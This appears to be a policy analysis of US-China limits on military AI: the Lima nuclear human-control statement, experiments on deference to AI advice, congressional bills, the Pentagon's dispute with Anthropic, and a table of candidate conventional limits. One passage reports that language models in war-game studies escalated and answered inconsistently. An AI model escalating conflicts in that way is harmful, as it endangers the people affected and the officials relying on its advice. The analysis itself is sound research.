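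The cadets were 21 to 26 years old and took part for very little course credit. They may have resisted bad advice because of their training, or because West Point selects people who would resist it anyway. The civilians took the test in 2022, when people had less experience with AI. The experiment also could not measure errors in which people fail to act because the software has raised no alarm. Other researchers have surveyed American military samples and found them cautious about how AI should be used, but attitudes are weaker evidence than behaviour. A comparable test of serving officers, or of officials who would advise a president, would be more useful than either this experiment or the surveys.

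### What a human decision-maker adds

In the West Point test, wrong advice usually did not change a cadet's answer. A person making the final decision can therefore stop some of a machine's mistakes, but not reliably all of them. A president could make the decision himself, as the Lima statement requires, and still follow a recommendation he had no good way to question. So a rule about "the decision" covers less than it seems to, though we cannot tell from the experiments how often a president would defer to a machine.

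There are reasons to expect more deference in a nuclear crisis than in the experiment. The cadets could look at the wings and tail themselves, but a leader who is told that missiles are on their way cannot look at them. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more of these errors when a machine is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. People might therefore find it especially hard to doubt a false warning from software that had been right for years.

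Leaders might be less likely to defer to AI in a nuclear crisis. Horowitz and Kahn note research suggesting that people grow more cautious about algorithms as the stakes rise, and a president would have commanders on the line who could object. But doubting a machine can also be dangerous. In 1988 the combat system on the American warship *Vincennes* correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the aircraft down. Some Chinese analysts hope AI will reduce false alarms, but leaders would benefit only if they trusted its assessment that no attack was coming.

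All of this evidence comes from settings very different from a government in a crisis. Payne's players lost points, but their decisions killed nobody and had no political consequences. Jensen and colleagues gave models no option to consult an ally, send a private message or ask for more information, which are among the first things a real government would try. They also tested the models as sold, while a ministry would add its own instructions and secret data and might get quite different answers. The percentages are best read as evidence that escalation, inconsistency and deference can happen, not as estimates of how likely they would be in Washington or Beijing.

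The evidence on deference to machines applies more closely to conventional war than to nuclear decisions. Fairly junior operators identify aircraft in seconds, and an officer who approved drone strikes at ten seconds each would have about as long as the respondents had. Horowitz and Kahn point to two accidents in 2003 in which failures in the American Patriot missile system's automated tracking and identification contributed to three deaths. The crews' established practice was to default to the automated settings. A rule requiring human approval for each conventional strike would face the same problem of deference far more often than a rule about nuclear launches.

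How the software presents its advice could affect how often people defer to it. Horowitz and Kahn's respondents had to give their own answer before they saw the machine's. An officer who sees the recommendation first, with a button to approve it, might defer more often, but neither experiment tested that arrangement.

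## Whether the statement answers the case against conventional limits

The Lima statement refutes the claim that China will not accept any limit on military AI. It provides much less evidence against the narrower claim that China refuses limits that would weaken its forces, because human control of nuclear launches weakened neither country's forces.

### The race argument, premise by premise

The premise that China will refuse limits is false if it means all limits, but American officials now make versions of the race argument that don't depend on it. In a June 2026 memorandum, the White House complained that rivals use military AI without proper oversight. The same month, the Russian state outlet Sputnik, citing Western media and an internal Pentagon document, reported that a revised US targeting doctrine warns that the speed of future wars and adversaries' success with AI may require fully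 autonomous systems. A promise about nuclear launches doesn't contradict these claims about what rivals do and can do.

The statement does not show whether China would cheat on limits on conventional military AI. Keeping a promise is evidence of reliability only when a government has a reason to break it, and China has no known reason to let a machine launch its nuclear missiles. Even perfect compliance would therefore reveal little about how China would behave under a rule on drones. The statement also created no procedure for detecting violations, so the United States has not learned whether it could detect one.

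Stokes (2025), an Asia specialist at the Center for a New American Security, suggested that Trump and Xi tell their governments to work out how to implement and verify the nuclear promise, and invite other nuclear powers to join. France and Britain had already issued similar statements. Even a modest procedure for checking launch rules would provide better evidence about cheating than anything the two sides have produced since Lima, but neither government has announced work on one.

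The harm from Chinese cheating would depend on how quickly the United States could respond. If a permitted drone and a forbidden one differ only in their software, the United States could recover from a breach fairly quickly. It could build and test an autonomous mode, leave it switched off, and turn it on after discovering that China had cheated. Recovery would be slower if the United States discovered the breach only when a war started, before its crews had practised with the autonomous mode. But China would have some reason to doubt an American promise if the forbidden software were already installed.

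The premise about speed concerns conventional combat, which the nuclear statement doesn't cover. Writers in both countries have held this premise for years. CNAS (2021) noted that Chinese scholars wrote of a battlefield "singularity" and some Americans of "hyperwar". Both terms mean combat too fast for people to control, and neither is based on a measurement.

The war with Iran offers a little evidence that a military can use AI to gain a great deal of speed without formally giving up the human decision. The Russian-language outlet RTVI, summarising a Washington Post report, writes that the US military used Anthropic's chatbot to identify almost a thousand targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 90 seconds. Under the rules that Sputnik describes as then in force, people still initiated the action. The figures don't show how long anyone looked at each target, and a war against Iran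 doesn't show what would happen if China jammed the links between American drones and their operators.

The United States limited itself first on nuclear weapons, and China partly followed. This shows that one country can adopt a limit alone and another can join it later, even though any American limit amounts to unilateral restraint according to the race argument. The sequence doesn't prove that the American promise caused the Chinese one, and neither country gave up much by making its promise.

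The United States has had its own policy on conventional weapons since 2012. If the worry were that rivals have no such policy, Washington should want them bound by the same rules. Yet in Geneva in September 2026, its delegates and Russia's removed the human check on targets. They also struck out requirements that autonomous weapons operate "predictably" and "reliably", according to UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI* (2026). RTVI reports that the Pentagon's own directive has provisions on human judgement and the laws of war that resemble some of the deleted ones.

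The most likely explanation is that the Pentagon was rewriting the directive at the time. It had missed the early September deadline, and no new version had appeared by the end of that month. Its negotiators had reason to avoid an international commitment to rules that their own department might soon loosen. If so, the obstacle that week was the United States' own weapons plans, regardless of what Beijing was willing to sign.

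### Using Lima against the race argument

The strongest argument from the Lima statement is that Washington can shape what Beijing accepts. The United States made the nuclear promise, pressed for it in an international text, and eventually got Xi to affirm part of it. Stokes builds on this to argue that competition is a reason to write rules, because rules set now could influence how armed forces use AI for decades. In his view, the United States can't lead in military AI unless it rejoins "the race to set the rules".

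Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, also uses the race with China to argue for limits. Introducing her AI Guardrails Act, she argued that "we must win the AI race against China" and that winning requires limits on the Pentagon, according to CBS News' *Slotkin proposes legislation to limit Defense Department's use of AI*. Her bill would require human authorisation before an autonomous weapon kills, and would ban the use of AI to launch nuclear weapons or spy on Americans. In the remarks CBS News quotes, she doesn't explain how limits on American forces would help them win. Stokes's version is more developed, since his rules would apply to other countries too.

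Coe and Vaynman's model of arms agreements suggests an answer to Stokes. Persuading China to affirm a limit that it would keep anyway is no evidence that it could be persuaded to give up a useful weapon. Stokes could reply that Washington has hardly tried, because it has mostly resisted international rules since he wrote in November 2025. His claim that American leadership would draw China into stricter rules remains untested.

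### Whether nuclear use is a special case

Opponents of conventional limits can reply that the Lima statement is not a precedent because nuclear launches are unique. Much of the research on arms control supports them. Drones and cyber weapons fall into Vaynman and Volpe's "dead zone" for arms control, and Scharre and Lamberth found that complete bans survive wars better than partial ones. A ban on machines launching nuclear weapons is complete, whereas a rule that lets a drone attack if an officer has approved the target is only a partial ban.

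Some American legislators have drawn the same line, with an absolute rule for the nuclear decision and a flexible one for other weapons. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill that would forbid any use of AI for a "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". For other weapons, it would require "appropriate levels of human judgment" and urge the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

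The proposals by Sisson and Jiang contain a good reply. A program that breaks into a nuclear command network carries no warhead but could still start a nuclear crisis, and a short-range nuclear weapon and a large conventional missile might destroy the same airfield. Whether a system carries a nuclear warhead is therefore an imperfect guide to how much harm a machine's mistake could do.

The stated reason for the limits in Slotkin's bill is that some decisions are "too risky and too consequential for machines to decide". Most drone strikes would not meet that description, because a typical mistake, however terrible for the people it kills, would not start a war between nuclear powers. But a few conventional attacks would meet it. The case for treating nuclear launches differently from conventional attacks is therefore sound for most conventional attacks but weak for those few.

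### The bills in Congress

Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, worked with Representative Suhas Subramanyam on a military AI bill, much of which ended up in the committee's defense bill. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) credits Kelly with the provision. The Arms Control Association traces most of the language to a separate bill by two other Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, with substantial portions from Kelly's. The committee's Republican majority accepted the provision into the base text, and the committee sent the defense bill to the full Senate by 18 votes to 9. Kelly voted against the bill because of its $1.15 trillion cost and Trump's war with Iran.

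The text would put the Pentagon's existing reviews of autonomous weapons into law and add requirements for the weapons themselves. They must:

- let human operators supervise them;
- have a method for intervening or ending an attack;
- have a fail-safe that allows manual control;
- give operators enough data to monitor them;
- keep records of the data and logic behind each choice of target;
- operate in line with international law and the rules of engagement.

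O'Shaughnessy and Oyer write that the amendment would effectively override Trump's order to revise the directive, because it would block the removal of people from the "kill chain". This slightly overstates the amendment's effect. It would stop the Pentagon from dropping the standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment", but that standard still has no clear definition, and none of the requirements obliges a person to approve each target.

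The requirement for a way to end an attack resembles the Chinese foreign ministry's position on suspending weapons. If Congress passed the requirement, it would bind the United States whatever China did, and the United States could ask China to accept it too without making any further concession.

Other Democrats wanted stricter limits. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed banning AI from nuclear targeting as well as launch, which would have gone further than the Lima statement. The committee left out the targeting ban. Its ban on machine launches was less contentious, since members of both parties had sought one in 2023.

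House and Senate negotiators had not finished the final bill by late November, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*. If they drop the AI provisions, supporters will have another chance to pass them. Democrats won both chambers on 3 November, and Reed is in line to chair the Senate committee from January 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026).

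### How the administration argues

The Trump administration rejects international regulation and values its lead over China, but it has also claimed an agreement with China on human control. Bessent defended this combination on CNBC, according to The Straits Times. He said the agreement had "nothing to do with competition" and that American laboratories still had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were using.

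If he meant competition to build the best models and chips, his position is reasonable, because two countries can race to develop a technology and still agree on how to use it. It would also mean that a member of Trump's cabinet was saying that rivalry with China doesn't rule out a shared limit on military AI, which is awkward for people who make the race argument.

If he meant military competition, the remark is less encouraging, because a rule that stopped either army from using a weapon it wanted would have a great deal to do with that competition. An agreement unrelated to it would be another limit that neither side has to give up anything to keep.

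Trump has been blunter about winning. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command and Conflict* (2025) quotes his pledge that the United States will "do whatever it takes to lead the world in artificial intelligence". It also cites Xi's call for self-reliance and mastery of all the core technologies, so both leaders intended to keep competing.

At the United Nations on 22 September 2026, Trump told the General Assembly that the United States completely rejected attempts to build a globalist system for controlling AI, RTVI reports. In Shenzhen he warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for human control, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). Trump's first objection is about sovereignty and his second is about economic growth, and he could hold both even if China kept every promise it made. An understanding between two presidents avoids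 the first objection because it creates no international body.

Emil Michael also brought up China in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, using the example of a hypersonic missile, but he mainly objected to a supplier setting limits in advance. In the June memorandum, Trump ordered agencies to ensure that no company could disable or alter an AI system that American forces depend on. He also told them to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against his policy, subject to waivers of up to a year. Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, note that many people see this as a response to the fight with Anthropic.

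A company's restrictions are unilateral, since Anthropic can't negotiate with the PLA. That makes the argument from competition with China stronger against a supplier's terms than against a treaty. But it doesn't follow that the government should have no limits on military AI, and Trump's memorandum makes commanders responsible for how they use it.

### What the Shenzhen understanding would change

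If Xi did agree to what Bessent described, the two countries have extended their agreement on human control beyond nuclear weapons for the first time. That would refute the claim that Beijing will discuss human control only for nuclear launches.

The agreement would still do little to weaken the narrower version of the race argument. In both countries, senior people already decide whether to launch a major operation, and neither military would gain much by handing that choice to software. Neither would have to change its plans, even for drones that pick their own targets once an operation begins. The Shenzhen agreement would cover a broader subject than the Lima statement, but in both cases Beijing and Washington would be agreeing to limits they expected to keep anyway.

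The agreement would matter more under a broad definition of "major". If any attack on a warship counted as major, the agreement would cover autonomous anti-ship weapons, which both navies might want in a war over Taiwan. But as TechRadar points out, neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor compliance. Until one of them does, the agreement gives no reason to cancel a weapon.

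The Pentagon is still planning its Autonomous Warfare Command, and the Senate's spending bill contains an additional $3 billion for the group that develops and buys drones, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. These plans don't violate the 2024 understanding, but they suggest that policymakers in Washington have not treated it as a reason to change what the military builds.

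The term "human control" could also be broad enough to cover these plans. According to Sputnik, the revised doctrine allows a move to systems in which AI initiates action "under human control". If that account is accurate, the Pentagon is using the phrase for weapons that start an attack by themselves, and Xi's officials could do the same.

### Limits that the same logic would support

The reasoning behind the Lima statement applies wherever the benefit of a machine's speed is smaller than the expected harm from its mistakes. A state in that position does not need trust or inspections to keep a human in control. Several limits on conventional weapons might at least partly meet this condition. The estimates below are rough judgements of the stakes, not measurements.

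| Possible limit | Value of letting a machine decide | Cost of a mistake | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only a person may start a cyberattack on the other side's nuclear command network | Low, because people plan such attacks in advance | A nuclear crisis | Software can spread there from another network |
| Only a person may start a cyberattack on power, finance or healthcare | Low for a planned attack, higher for automatic defence | Civilian deaths and retaliation | Defences that strike back automatically |
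| Only a person may order the first attack on the other country's territory | Low | A war between nuclear powers | Deciding whose territory counts |
| A person must approve each strike on launchers that may carry nuclear warheads | High, because launchers move | A nuclear crisis | China would benefit more |
| People must be able to stop any weapon at any time | High where the enemy jams radio links | Usually local | Drones that lose contact |
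| A person must approve every strike | High | Usually local | Checking compliance, and unequal losses |

A rule on attacks against nuclear command networks has the best chance. It is short, it covers a recognisable target, and both countries would be safer if each kept it. Sisson and Jiang have already proposed versions of it. Its weakness, like the Lima statement's, is that it would mostly record what both sides do anyway, since a government would probably want a person to authorise such an attack even without an agreement. It could still be useful because it would give officers who design cyber tools a reason to stop them from spreading into nuclear systems, which neither the Lima statement nor Directive 3000.09 now does.

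The rule about territory is one way to give "major military action" a meaning that outsiders can at least partly check, because they can see where a missile lands, though not who ordered the launch. The rule would still let software shoot down an incoming missile in space, as in Michael's example, but it would cover an automatic counterattack on the launch site.

It would also raise the dispute over Taiwan. Beijing claims the island, and Washington could not sign a text that treated an attack there as an attack on Chinese territory. The two governments might avoid the problem by naming only the Chinese mainland and the fifty American states, but that would leave out the ships and islands where a war would most likely begin.

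Mobile launchers are the hardest case, because a mistaken strike could start a nuclear crisis and a delayed one could miss. A limit would also protect any conventional missiles that China made to look like nuclear ones, which would give China a reason to mix the two and make them harder to tell apart. Washington might accept a limit only if China separated its nuclear launchers from its conventional ones. That would be a real concession, and satellites could partly verify it.

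A requirement that people be able to stop any weapon has support in both Washington and Beijing, but it is hard to meet wherever the enemy jams communications. Governments could make it easier to meet by applying it only to weapons that can travel far or stay active for days. A drone that runs out of power after 20 minutes needs a recall signal less than an underwater vehicle that can hunt for a month does.

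Human approval of every strike is a much stricter rule than the others, and the Lima statement gives its supporters almost no help.

### A limit can be negotiable and still be a bad idea

The Lima statement is evidence only about what limits China will agree to, not about whether those limits are wise. People on both sides of this debate often treat these two questions as one, but China could agree to an unwise limit or reject a wise one.

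Beijing might accept a rule requiring human approval for every conventional strike because American drones, operating far from home, would lose more under it than Chinese drones. The rule would then be negotiable but possibly bad for the United States, and its opponents would have a good argument against it that didn't depend on Chinese cheating.

Opponents of conventional limits also have an argument that does not depend on competition with China. In the June memorandum, the White House argued that AI can "enable precise operations that minimize harm to civilians". If a machine identified targets more accurately than a tired soldier, requiring the soldier to decide could lead to more deaths. Whether it would depends on how the weapons perform, which an agreement with China would not settle.

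Some limits are worth having even if China never adopts them. KJZZ reports that congressional auditors surveyed ten Pentagon AI projects in 2026 and found that officials at six of them had identified risks in using their systems in real operations. An unreliable weapon may hit an army's own troops or miss the enemy, whatever its rival does. The Senate text would require tests against an enemy who adapts and create a record of failures and near misses. These measures would delay some weapons, but they might make American forces stronger.

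Limits also need people to carry them out. The Pentagon's operational test office would have to check the weapons, but the administration's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, the Arms Control Association notes. If Congress passed the requirement and accepted the cut, the limit would go mostly unenforced.

Requiring human approval for strikes guarantees little by itself. On the first day of the war with Iran, a missile hit a school and killed 175 people, most of them young girls. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer cite Kevin Baker, a technology scholar, who argues that the targeting system, Maven, had relied on old information. The building had stopped being part of a Revolutionary Guard compound by 2016. "People failed to update a database," Baker wrote, and others had built a system fast enough "to make that failure lethal". If he is right, an officer who approved the target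 from the same data would probably have made the same mistake. A requirement to check the age of the data before a strike might have prevented it, and the United States could adopt one without China's agreement.
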